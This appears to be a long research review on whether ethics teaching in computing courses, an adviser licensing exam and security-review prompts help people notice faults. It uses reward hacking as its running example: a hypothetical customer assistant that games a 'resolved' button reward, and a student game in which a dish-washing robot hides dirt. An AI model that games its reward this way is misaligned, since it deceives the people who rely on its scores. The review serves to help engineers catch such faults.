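Students in the Harvard pilot filled in a short survey after each module. In every course with published results, at least 80% agreed that the session was interesting. The share who agreed that it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues ranged from 60% in Introduction to AI to 100% in Data Systems. Grosz and colleagues don't report how many students responded, and some groups may have been tiny. All five percentages for Introduction to AI are multiples of 20, as they would be if five students had replied, so the 60% could be three students. The published results omit the machine learning course.

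The Harvard surveys are good evidence that computing students don't resent having a philosopher visit their courses, which was a reasonable worry. Nobody surveyed the students beforehand, so the results can't show that anyone changed.

At Northeastern, Kopec and colleagues surveyed students in five courses both before and after the modules. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Of the 431 students, 189 completed usable surveys both times. Students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

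| Statement, shortened | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need the work of experts from several disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

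The statement about enrolling served as a check because it concerns the past, so a module should not affect students' answers, yet agreement rose by 0.08. Agreement that designers should consider moral implications rose by the same amount, and agreement about experts by slightly less, so neither change is convincing evidence of an effect. The shifts on values in design and on the law were significantly larger than the shift on the check. The shift on the law is also the hardest to explain as a general drift towards agreeing, because agreement with that statement fell. Many students had little room to improve, since 64% already strongly agreed that designers should consider moral implications.

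In the second survey, Kopec and colleagues also asked students whether the module had improved their ability to notice the possible ethical implications of the course material. The average answer was 4.13 out of 5. This was the survey's only item about noticing, and it is a self-rating with no earlier score to compare it with. To check whether students were just being polite, the researchers asked if the module had made them better programmers. The average was 2.58, below the neutral point of 3, so students were not agreeing with everything. They could still have given the module too much credit for something it was obviously meant to teach.

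Northeastern had no control group, but a 2022 University of Toronto study by Diane Horton and colleagues did. According to *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of the study, 217 students in a second programming course for intended computer science majors took two modules on contact tracing for COVID-19, an application of the algorithms they were studying. Each student argued on behalf of an assigned party, such as health professionals or people most concerned about privacy. The comparison group was 624 students in a different second programming course that had no modules.

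Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. The average rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among students who took the modules and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the others. The final gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is slightly more than a medium effect by the usual convention and large for two modules. The students were not randomly assigned, and the comparison group had more women and more students who were the first in their families to attend university. But the similar starting scores make it less likely that such differences explain the whole gap.

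In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied students who had modules in several courses and concluded that more is not necessarily better, although Grosz and colleagues had expected each module to reinforce the last. A modest number, spaced over the degree, may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence.

That is useful for planning a timetable, but it doesn't refute the case for repetition. Confidence may level off after a module or two while skill keeps growing with practice. A department that wanted engineers to check transcripts out of habit would need to measure whether they do, because a survey of confidence can't show it.

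Virginia Tech's results show that confidence does not rise everywhere. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in CS*, added assignments to three courses in spring 2024 and surveyed students at the start and end. The study had no control group.

| Course | Students with both surveys | What they did | Where confidence rose significantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software design, second year | 444 | Three online discussions | Knowing how ethics will arise in their careers, identifying issues, reasoning about them, defending a position |
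| Algorithms, third year | 121 | Four written assignments | The same, except identifying issues |
| Final project, fourth year | 38 | Ethics questions about their own software | Knowing how ethics will arise in their careers |

In the algorithms course, students' average confidence in finding issues rose only slightly, though this is the skill that matters most for catching failures. Students read about real problems, such as discrimination in queues for organ transplants, and wrote about how to address them. The readings identified the issues for them, which may explain why they gained more confidence in discussing issues than in finding them.

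In the final-project course, students had to list at least three ethical implications of their own software in the third week, then explain at the end how they had handled them. Only this assignment, of the three, asked students to look for problems in something they were building. Farghally and colleagues acknowledge that the flat results may reflect the small class. They also note that these students had already taken a required separate ethics course, which may have raised their confidence earlier, but the study has no comparison that could establish whether it did.

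### What students did when researchers tested them

*Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) outlines an experiment in which Noelle Brown of the University of Utah randomly assigned 85 students to one of two lessons on K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups. One lesson taught the method through a story with an ethical problem in it, while the other used only abstract, numerical examples. Brown tested students before and after the lesson on their technical knowledge and their ability to spot ethical issues.

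Of the studies of computing modules here, this study comes closest to measuring detection, because its test of issue-spotting doesn't depend on students judging themselves. It also tests technical knowledge, which addresses the common objection that ethics takes time and attention away from the real subject. That objection is much weaker if students learn K-means equally well from a story.

The conference abstract gives the design but no results. *Evaluating Micro-Insertion as a Method for Teaching Responsible Computing*, published by Brown and two colleagues in 2025, reports results from a randomised experiment that may be the same study. An experiment with about 42 students in each group can detect only fairly large effects. The margin of error on a difference between groups is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, though adjusting for the first test would narrow it. The experiment also had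 no group that took a separate course.

The best results on performance in machine learning come from the University of Colorado Boulder. In *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025) studied a graduate machine learning course from spring 2024 that covered ethics throughout the semester. Students predicted breast cancer survival and looked for bias between social groups. They also trained a neural network to recognise objects and applied methods for explaining its outputs. In a team project, they built a system to detect depression from speech, checked whether it leaked private information and experimented with ways to reduce bias. This embedding was much more extensive than two visits from a philosopher, and students had to do technical work on the ethical problems as well as discuss them.

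Of 86 students, 38 answered the survey in the first week and 66 in the last, with 33 answering both. They rated 28 statements about ethical AI, which the researchers combined into four attitude scores. None of the four scores changed significantly. Students also rated how much each part of the teaching had helped them, and the average was 2.41 out of 3. But the scale ran from "neutral" to "strongly helped", so students could not give a negative rating.

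The more informative part of the survey asked students to review three proposed systems and write down any questions or concerns. One system estimated lung damage from X-rays, another listened for signs of depression through people's phones, and the third used CVs to pick ten job candidates to interview. The researchers sorted the concerns into themes, such as privacy and human oversight, and scored the depth of each discussion, giving 1 for a bare mention, 2 for a detailed description and 3 for an analysis of trade-offs.

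Average depth rose from 1.40 to 1.60. Among the 33 students who answered both times, it rose by 0.29, which was statistically significant. By the end of the course, students had more to say about the concerns they raised, but they did not raise significantly more kinds of concern. The number of themes per essay rose only from 1.69 to 1.74. Greater depth is valuable to an engineer explaining a known problem to her manager, but the number of themes is probably a better guide to whether she would notice the problem in the first place.

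Even the gain in depth is uncertain. The study had no comparison group of untaught students, Jayapal and colleagues could not tell whether students had used generative AI to write their essays, and they do not say whether the scorers knew which essays came from the end of the course.

The X-ray question contained a problem very like misgeneralization. The developers had trained the system on images from a single private hospital, but radiologists would use it in many settings. A system trained that way might rely on features of that hospital's patients or equipment and fail elsewhere. It is hard to tell from the published scores whether more students noticed this problem after the course, because the researchers counted worries about unrepresentative training data under "fairness", and they dropped that theme from the analysis after the scorers agreed on its depth only about half the time.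 It would be worth rescoring the essays only for whether the student noticed that all the images came from one hospital.

Before the course, students wrote in more depth about technical challenges than about ethical concerns. Students might therefore think more carefully about a reward that customers or models can game if their lecturer presented it as a bug, since it is a technical fault as well as a possible source of harm.

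### Practice with faulty rewards

Most of these modules are about fairness, privacy and responsibility, but a course in Japan covered alignment directly. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate elective at a science and engineering university, with one three-and-a-half-hour class a week. It began with the basics of machine learning and moved on to topics including misspecified rewards, oversight and attacks on language models. Students wrote no code. For the midterm, teams chose a failure, such as a misspecified reward, and proposed ways to test for it and reduce the risk. The final project was a longer plan of the same kind.

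This was a separate course, so it is no evidence for embedding and only weak evidence for separate teaching. Of 35 students, 19 answered a survey at the end. Sixteen felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aims for ethics and safety reasoning, while two felt they had not achieved them at all. If satisfied students were more likely to reply, the true share could be much lower than 16 in 19. Tan and colleagues did not test students before or after the course or have anyone score the projects blind. One team turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which is impressive but is mostly evidence about that team.

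Several students asked for coding or for short demonstrations of a system failing. This seems sensible, because a student can write a good plan for catching reward hacking without ever having questioned a rising score in practice.

Tan and colleagues also compared what other courses have students do, looking for structured technical practice such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses, auditing it for bias, examining its internal workings or replicating a safety paper. Their selection, shown here in part, is illustrative and based on public course descriptions.

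| Course | What students do | Technical safety practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, Introduction to AI Safety | Assignments and a final project | Yes |
| UC Berkeley, Intro to AI Safety (student-led) | Readings and two or three small projects | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon, Trustworthy AI | Assignments and projects | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact, alignment and governance | Readings, mentored projects and peer feedback | Partial |
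| Princeton, AI Safety | Readings, seminar presentations and a final talk | Limited |
| MIT, Ethics for Engineers | Case discussions and essays | Limited |
| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Workshops, short presentations and a paper | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba, Human-Centered AI | Seminars, essays and presentations | Limited or varies |

The rating for Princeton is doubtful, because Tan and colleagues write elsewhere that its students do coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers. The other ratings show fairly clearly that courses about AI safety tend to include technical practice and courses about ethics tend to assign essays. Most of this practice is in courses that students take because they are already interested in safety, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, a field-building programme outside the universities. A student who takes only a standard machine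 learning course with a fairness module may never try to break a model.

Even in a technical exercise, a student assigned to attack a model knows she is supposed to find a weakness, so she gets no practice in deciding when a model that seems successful deserves a closer look.

Some exercises on faulty rewards are short enough to fit into an ordinary technical course. Mediavilla Southwood, Pons Echevarria and colleagues, students at two universities in Barcelona, ran a game for data science students about a robot that washes dishes. One side played the robot and looked for ways to earn its reward without doing the job properly. The other side played the developers and rewrote the reward to prevent this, after which the robot's side tried again.

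Six groups played the game, and their ideas were similar. Most of the robots hid the dirt by stacking the dishes, turning them over or painting them. Players found it harder to think of other kinds of cheating, such as dirtying clean dishes to earn the reward for washing them again. The organisers ran no test before or after the game, so it is unclear what anyone learned. But the answers fit the worry that students may learn to recognise only one kind of trick, so that an engineer who expects a system to hide bad work may not suspect one that creates extra work for itself.

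In an assignment that Farghally and colleagues describe, Brown and colleagues had students in an AI course modify shortest-path algorithms to find the safest path instead. The exercise is still mainly about programming, but students have to decide what the algorithm should minimise, which is also the central decision in designing a reward.

Dougherty's position paper of November 2026 proposes an even smaller addition to courses on the theory of computation. Students already do exercises on reductions, in which they transform one problem into another. Dougherty would have them add a short commentary after the mathematics, describing a real system that depends on such a transformation and naming something that it fails to preserve. For example, a company that uses a classifier to choose employees has treated hiring as a classification problem and lost whatever the classifier doesn't measure.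 The customer assistant's designers did the same when they treated "the customer got an answer" as "the customer pressed the button". A student who had done this exercise a dozen times might well ask what the button press fails to capture. Dougherty says explicitly that he supports the proposal by argument and has no data on whether it works.

### Do students who feel prepared notice more?

Sorting the results by the five outcomes shows how much of the evidence concerns students' views of themselves.

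| Outcome | Results |
| --- | --- |
| Attitude | Interest and confidence rose at Toronto, and some attitudes shifted at Northeastern. Confidence rose in two Virginia Tech courses and hardly at all in the third. Colorado's attitude scores did not change. |
| Knowledge | Colorado students analysed concerns in more depth. Students in Japan believed that they had learned a lot. |
| Unprompted detection | No measurements. Colorado's essays and Brown's test of issue-spotting come closest. |
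| Speaking up | No observations. Students in two Virginia Tech courses felt more able to defend a position. |
| A better project | No measurements, although Virginia Tech's final-year students had to report how they had handled problems in their own software. |

Kopec and colleagues argue that self-reports, though fallible, are some evidence that modules help students notice ethical problems. This limited claim is fair, because students know things about themselves that a researcher doesn't. A student who says a module taught her nothing, for example, is probably worth believing.

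However, students' ability to notice problems is especially hard for them to judge themselves, because they don't know how many they missed. A student whose program crashes knows that something is wrong, but one who overlooks a faulty reward just sees a good score. Her sense of how well she is doing may therefore have little to do with the share of problems she actually catches. A module could even make students so confident that they check less carefully, though none of these evaluations tested for that.

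Colorado's data allow a partial check of whether good attitudes go with good analysis, because the same students answered the questionnaire and wrote the essays. The correlations between the four attitude scores and average essay depth ranged from −0.12 to 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. None was statistically significant. With about 100 completed surveys, these results make a strong relationship unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one, especially since scoring essays for depth is imprecise.

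The questionnaire measured students' beliefs about ethical AI, not how prepared they felt, so the check doesn't directly refute the claim that confident students are better prepared. It does show that students' attitudes didn't predict who would write the best analyses. Confidence might be a better predictor, but the studies that found the clearest gains in confidence didn't test performance. The Toronto study suggested that future work test, among other things, whether students can identify ethical issues in specific scenarios.

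Grades on the modules' own assignments are not a reliable substitute. Dougherty cites a review of students' attitudes, which found that students who see no value in an ethics exercise tend to write whatever earns marks under the rubric. If a lecturer marks a values analysis by counting the affected groups it names, students will list as many as they can. This is a small case of people gaming a measure, and it would make a good example for the class.

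A real gain in skill would also have to transfer beyond the course. Grosz and colleagues wanted to follow Harvard's students through the rest of their degrees and into their careers. Dougherty reports that he knows of no test of whether students in theory courses carry ethical reasoning into later technical courses. Northeastern's team was also planning modules for practising engineers, reasoning that most people who build AI systems have already left university. For those engineers, the test of transfer would be whether they used what they learned in their next project at work.

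## Does ethics teaching change what people do at work?

Ethics teaching can change conduct at work, at least in finance. Because a licensing exam changed, some American investment advisers had to study more ethics than others, and those advisers later committed less misconduct. The evidence from computing is thinner. It also suggests that an engineer who notices a fault may not be able to get anyone to fix it.

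### The investment adviser exam

People who want to sell investment advice in the United States have to pass exams to register. One exam, the Series 66, mixes technical questions about markets and investments with questions about securities law and unethical practices. Before 2010, rules and ethics made up 80% of the questions. The exam's designers then cut that share to 50% after calls for more technical training.

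Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed the older version of the exam, which had more ethics, with those who had passed the newer one. Those who passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct, which ranges from failing to tell customers about the risks of an investment to forging signatures and outright theft. The data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017, according to *Study finds ethics can be taught* (Sutherland, 2020), a summary for general readers.

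The result is more convincing than most because how much ethics the advisers had to study depended largely on when they took the exam, not on their own choice. Kowaleski and colleagues also compared advisers only with others who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year. For example, two advisers at one branch of a bank in 2014 might have passed the exam a year apart, one in 2009 and the other in 2010. They would have the same managers, sales targets and regulators, so these are unlikely to explain why one adviser breaks more rules than the other.

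The adviser who passed in 2009 has probably been in the job longer, but the researchers adjusted for experience. The new exam may also have attracted different people. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that neither this possible difference in who took the exam nor better knowledge of specific rules fully explained the result. They think the older exam changed advisers' sense of what conduct was acceptable.

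The pass mark changed at the same time. Pass the Test (2009), an exam-preparation company, warned customers that the mark would rise from 71% to 75% in January 2010. A higher pass mark should keep out some weaker candidates, which would tend to make the newer advisers look better, so it probably doesn't explain why they did worse.

The higher passing mark did not make up for the lost ethics questions either. NASAA, the regulators' association that designs the exam, gives topic weights in its *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) that imply 100 questions. If the older version also had 100, a candidate who got every technical question right could pass it with 51 of the 80 questions on rules and ethics (64%). The same candidate could pass the newer version with 25 of 50 (50%).

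The change affected the least experienced advisers most. It had little or no effect on people who had already committed misconduct as financial representatives, a job that new advisers have usually held for about five years. Sutherland describes the exam as "priming" people to behave well later by exposing them to the rules early. That is encouraging for universities, whose students have few bad habits from work to unlearn. But undergraduates gained less than working professionals in the pooled business-ethics studies, so teaching ethics earlier may not always work better.

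The study does not show whether a separate course or embedded teaching works better, because both versions of the exam combined ethics and technical questions and differed only in the amount of each. More ethics also meant less technical material. Sutherland points out that advisers who studied more technical material may have given their clients better advice, which the researchers did not measure. A machine learning lecturer faces the same trade-off when she takes time from optimisation to teach ethics.

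### Breaking a rule and missing a fault

An adviser who forges a customer's signature knows that she is forging it, so training can stop her by making her less willing to do it. MIT Sloan quotes Sutherland making a similar suggestion, that ethics training may lead advisers to value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder. The engineer reviewing the customer assistant doesn't want to deceive anyone and believes that the score is rising because the assistant is improving. Stronger scruples would help her only if they also led her to check whether that is true.

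Some misconduct is closer to an engineer's mistake. For example, an adviser may forget to mention a risk, and knowing the rule well could prevent that. Engineers could have similar rules, such as reading a sample of transcripts before accepting a rise in the reward. The exam study gives some reason to expect that people who have studied such rules would follow them more often, but much less reason to expect that they would find a fault no rule covers.

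Kowaleski, quoted by Juta CompliNews, said that business people often don't recognise when they are making an ethical decision. If the exam worked partly by helping advisers recognise them, it would have more in common with teaching engineers to detect alignment failures. But an adviser who recognises that a sale would be unfair to a customer is still judging her own conduct, and she already knows most of the facts.

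The most relevant results concern how advisers reacted to wrongdoing by others. In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to generate fees and meet sales targets. This was a human version of reward hacking, since the number of accounts rose while customers got nothing they wanted. Among the bank's advisers, those who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave after the scandal. By then the story was in the newspapers, so they didn't need to detect anything themselves.

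The more suggestive finding is that, across all the firms, a scandal was more likely to break at a firm the year after advisers with more ethics training left. Sutherland notes that employees often see early signs of trouble, such as aggressive selling or a failure to discipline people who break the rules. The trained advisers may have spotted these signs sooner than their colleagues, or everyone may have spotted them and the trained advisers were less willing to tolerate them. The departures are consistent with both explanations.

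The departures do help with another doubt about the study, which is that advisers who knew the rules well might just have been better at avoiding detection, since researchers can count only recorded misconduct. People who had learned only how to hide misconduct would have little reason to leave a firm that was about to have a scandal. But leaving does not warn the customers, and an engineer who quietly changed jobs would leave the faulty reward in place.

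### Reading a code of ethics

Asking staff to read a code of ethics would probably cost a company less than teaching them ethics, but it may not change their decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short cases to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked how they would respond. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM's code, and found that this made no observable difference to their responses.

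If the two groups were about the same size, the study could have missed an effect smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Its result is still evidence against a single reading having a large effect. The contrast with the adviser exam is plausible, because candidates had to learn the rules well enough to pass and their careers depended on passing. As with other written cases, participants knew there was a decision to make, so the study did not test whether the code would help them notice a problem in ordinary work.

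After the study, Murphy-Hill asked in NC State (2018), the university's news release, what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. One possible answer, based on the study's own data, is to tell engineers news stories about unethical practices. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, reports that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may be more careful anyway. But the idea is easy to test, and it fits the earlier argument that people remember a lesson when something resembles it. An engineer who has heard about a model that cheated on its tests can compare her own results with that case, which she can't do with a sentence about avoiding harm.

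### Computing students after the course

The University of Toronto's modules made students more confident in class. In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) then studied whether the benefit extended to industrial or research placements. They asked whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own and made them better at recognising ethical issues at work, and whether students felt the modules had helped them handle those issues. They concluded that modules can have these effects, but called for further assessment.

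This comes closer to unprompted detection than a classroom test does, because nobody hands a student on placement a case and tells her to find the problem. However, recognition at work is very hard to measure. If one student reports two ethical issues from her placement and another reports none, the first may be more observant, or her company may have had more problems. Researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know what each student could have noticed. The students' views on whether a module helped are self-ratings, which have the same weaknesses here as in the classroom.

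The effect of one module may also not last. Abdalla and colleagues describe an earlier Toronto study in which students' interest and confidence fell between semesters, then recovered when they took another module. After graduation, students get no more modules unless an employer provides them.

In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Aadarsh Padiyath and three colleagues surveyed a broader group, people in the United States with a computing education. They ran two online surveys and kept 474 responses from one and 464 from the other after removing people who failed attention checks. A little over half of the respondents were undergraduates, and the average age was 29. About 62% had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

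The table compares people who had taken such a course with people who hadn't, adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. The differences are the published coefficients converted to standard deviations.

| Scale | A typical view, paraphrased | Course-takers' lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal effectiveness | I could voice my views on ethical issues in a project | 0.6 |
| System responsiveness | Workplaces respond when employees raise concerns | 0.6 |
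| Techno-solutionism | A large enough dataset can overcome any bias in its collection | 0.4 |
| Valuing ethics training | Engineers should learn about the social impact of software | 0.2 |
| Valuing marginalised perspectives | Public software needs input from marginalised groups | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Valuing technical training | Engineers should learn about data structures | 0.0 |

The result for techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve problems, is worrying. An engineer who thinks enough data will overcome any bias may respond to a suspicious result by collecting more data of the same kind, which would not expose misgeneralization. The shopper who relied on blue stickers could buy another thousand avocados from the same supplier and still think the rule worked.

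Padiyath and colleagues suggest that ethics courses may reinforce the idea that ethical problems are technical puzzles with technical solutions. A class that repairs a biased algorithm by the end of the hour could easily give that impression. Alternatively, optimistic people may be more likely both to take the course and to trust technology. Course-takers probably weren't just agreeing with more statements, because they didn't also give technical training a higher rating.

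The survey also asked people with industry experience whether they had encountered an ethical concern at work. Of the 278 people analysed, 132 had. They valued ethics training and marginalised perspectives slightly more than those who hadn't, but scored about the same on techno-solutionism. Among the 132, people who had acted on the concern, for example by talking to a manager or refusing to work on the project, scored higher on personal effectiveness and system responsiveness than those who hadn't acted.

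These relationships are weak, with coefficients between 0.12 and 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Padiyath and colleagues set a stricter threshold than usual for statistical significance (p < 0.017) because they tested several scales for a link with noticing. The published standard errors imply p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04 for the two scales linked to noticing, so both seem to miss that threshold.

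The direction of cause is also uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who reports a problem and sees her manager fix it will probably come to believe that workplaces respond to concerns. An engineer who answered "no" to the question about noticing problems might work at a well-run company, or might have missed every problem there.

The published analysis did not test whether people who had taken a course were more likely to notice or act on a concern. Courses could lead people to act by raising their confidence, but the effect would be weak even if both links were causal. Multiplying the coefficient for courses and personal effectiveness (0.30) by the one for personal effectiveness and acting (0.16) gives about 0.05.

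The survey also provides no evidence about embedded teaching on its own, because respondents were asked only whether they had completed a dedicated course. Someone who had learned ethics through modules in programming courses might truthfully have answered no and been counted as untaught. If embedded teaching works, such respondents would make separate courses look less effective than they are.

### Ethics in the job search

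Choosing where to apply is one important ethical decision that students make before they start work. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, ethical concerns ranked last, below even location and workplace culture, with an average rank of 5.01 against 2.31 for pay. A lack of teaching probably doesn't explain this, because 56% of the universities with more than one respondent required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the others had mandatory ethics modules.

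Some students had applied to companies with poor records on issues that worried them, such as privacy. The survey then showed these students examples of those records and asked whether the examples changed their minds. Only 55% said they were now less likely to apply. About a fifth of those whose decision did not change said the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. Others argued that someone else would take the job if they didn't, or that managers and lawmakers were responsible.

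The students who gave these answers might still report a faulty reward. Turning down a well-paid job in a poor market is a large sacrifice, while reporting a bug may take ten minutes and earn a manager's thanks. But some of the excuses could carry over to technical work. Several students said their view would depend on the specific project or on how close their own role was to the harm, and an engineer can reason the same way about a reward that another team designed.

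The students also underestimated how much their peers cared. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern was the typical view in their field. For companies that damage people's mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. This matters because an engineer who thinks she is the only person worried about a training run may keep quiet.

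### From noticing to speaking up

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns they had had at work and what happened next. Respondents had been coding for an average of 17 years. Some worried about a single bug, others about a feature or a whole product, and a few about whether their industry should exist. Concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged what the organisation wanted.

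One engineer found an error in software that simulated construction cranes. Several high-profile crane accidents had happened recently, and the company was anxious to get its simulations right. It investigated at once and traced the error to a data entry mistake.

The same engineer also worked on a system that decided whether properties were eligible for insurance. The client wanted it to round down map coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He proposed adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He had noticed the problem and reported it clearly in both cases, and the main difference was that the crane company wanted to hear about it.

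A manager's agreement did not always lead to a change either. Another engineer objected to an app that tracked employees' locations through their own phones, and suggested turning the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His manager shared the concern about privacy but rejected the fix as too much work.

A gamed reward looks more like the crane error than the insurance rule, because the company presumably wants its assistant to answer questions and should welcome a report that it isn't. But the engineer's manager may have promised his boss a higher rate of resolved queries. Fixing the reward would lower that score and require another training run, so the manager might not welcome the same report.

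Personal circumstances affected what people felt able to do. Interviewees mentioned their dependants, their savings, and work visas that would force them to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Many respondents said hostile or hierarchical workplaces made it harder to raise concerns. Friendly workplaces could too, because some people found it awkward to challenge a boss they liked. One said working remotely had made it easier to object.

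Engineers sometimes succeeded by appealing to the organisation's interests. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying people from their faces would lead to surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by arguing that the team had too few people for the original plan. The engineer with the customer assistant could do something similar, since her manager may pay more attention to "customers are leaving without an answer" than to "the objective is misspecified", although both describe the same fault.

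Sometimes no one seems responsible for a fault. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers and described AI development as a supply chain of separate components and services. Engineers took responsibility for the parts under their direct control and could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. Abdalla and colleagues add that engineers saw the ethical consequences of their work as too many steps away.

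This division of labour could hide the customer assistant's fault from everyone. One team supplies the language model, another builds the "resolved" button, a third turns button presses into a reward, and a fourth reports the score. The button records every press correctly and the reward follows its specification, so each team can test its own part and find nothing wrong. The fault appears only when someone asks whether a press means the customer got an answer. Embedded teaching might make this worse if each module dealt only with the component its host course covers. A separate course or a final project could instead follow a system from start to finish. Neither the interviews nor the surveys tested that idea.

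### Does authority matter more than education?

Widder and colleagues argue that the main problem is power. They think ethics teaching should help engineers identify issues and also prepare them to get those issues resolved, including by acting together. They cite a review of technology ethics courses that found most aim to teach students to recognise ethical issues, while fewer than a quarter cover the economic forces that affect whether anyone acts on them.

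Other evidence supports part of this argument. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley. They found that 78% agreed that people who create technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals, and 81% said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products a fair amount or a great deal. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74% of the same developers would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, and more than half had regretted the social impact of a project. Most seem to have known that technology can do harm but been willing to build harmful features anyway.

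However, knowing that technology can harm democracy is much easier than noticing that a particular reward is faulty. The interviews can't show that noticing is easy, because Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had a concern. An engineer who had worked for years on a system with a serious fault, without noticing it, would have had nothing to report. The researchers also say that their sample can't show how common any concern is. The interviews show that power can be an obstacle after someone notices a problem, but they provide little evidence about how often people notice one.

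The adviser exam is evidence against the stronger claim that education matters little without authority, because advisers who had studied more ethics behaved better than colleagues with much the same managers and incentives. But an adviser doesn't need anyone's permission not to forge a signature, while an engineer may need a manager's approval to change a reward or stop an expensive training run. When the problem lay with the firm, many of the better-trained advisers left, as did some of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed.

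So education probably matters most where people control the outcome themselves, and authority matters more where they have to persuade someone else. Catching an alignment failure usually involves both situations. An engineer can often decide for herself to read the transcripts, but she may need help to act on what she finds.

Whether a company would fix more gamed rewards by improving noticing or by improving reporting and fixing depends on its current rates. Suppose that engineers at one company notice 20% of gamed rewards and report 80% of those they notice, and that managers fix 80% of those reported. The company fixes about 13% of its gamed rewards (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8). If engineers reported every gamed reward they noticed and managers fixed every one reported, the figure would rise only to 20%, whereas training that doubled the share engineers noticed would raise it to about 26%.

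At another company, engineers notice 80% of gamed rewards but report only 40% of the ones they notice, and managers fix only 40% of the ones reported. This company also fixes about 13% of gamed rewards, but perfect noticing would raise that only to 16%. Making engineers feel safe to report problems would help far more, since doubling the share they report would raise the figure to about 26%. A company that doesn't know which of these it resembles could find out by planting a few faults and recording whether each one is noticed, reported and fixed.

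## Do trained people notice a fault that nobody has pointed out?

A company could test whether people notice faults by planting some, a method already used in software security. Experiments in that field show that people often miss faults they know how to recognise because they are concentrating on something else. Reminding people while they work helps a great deal, whereas general awareness training seems to help very little. The evidence on practice with feedback is promising but limited.

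### Code reviewers and two planted flaws

Before new code goes into a product, another programmer usually reads it and comments on any problems. Like an engineer checking a training run, the reviewer must decide whether to approve something that appears to work.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly.

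The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four groups. One group received no instruction about security. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security problems. Of these three, one group also received a general checklist of 22 items, and another received a tailored checklist of seven items, all relevant to the code they were reviewing.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the leaked password | Found the weak scrambling |
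| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the bottom right cell, but its own count is 28 of 41, which is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but eight is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With both flaws pooled, the chance of finding one was 54% with the instruction and 12% without it, or about four and a half times as high. That is still a large effect for an instruction that takes a few seconds to read.

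Reviewers were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should have had similar knowledge of security. The instruction raised detection by about 40 percentage points for each flaw, so roughly two in five reviewers could find the flaw but would not have looked for it without being asked. Many others missed it even when they were looking. The reviewers' explanations suggest that the main reason for missing a flaw depends on the flaw. Among those who had no instruction and missed the leaked password, nine said they had focused on something other than security and four said they lacked the knowledge. For the weak scrambling, ten blamed a lack of knowledge or experience and five blamed their focus.

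Only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found the leaked password. That reviewer worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about sensitive data turning up in logs. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier suggestion that engineers should hear about real failures in work like their own.

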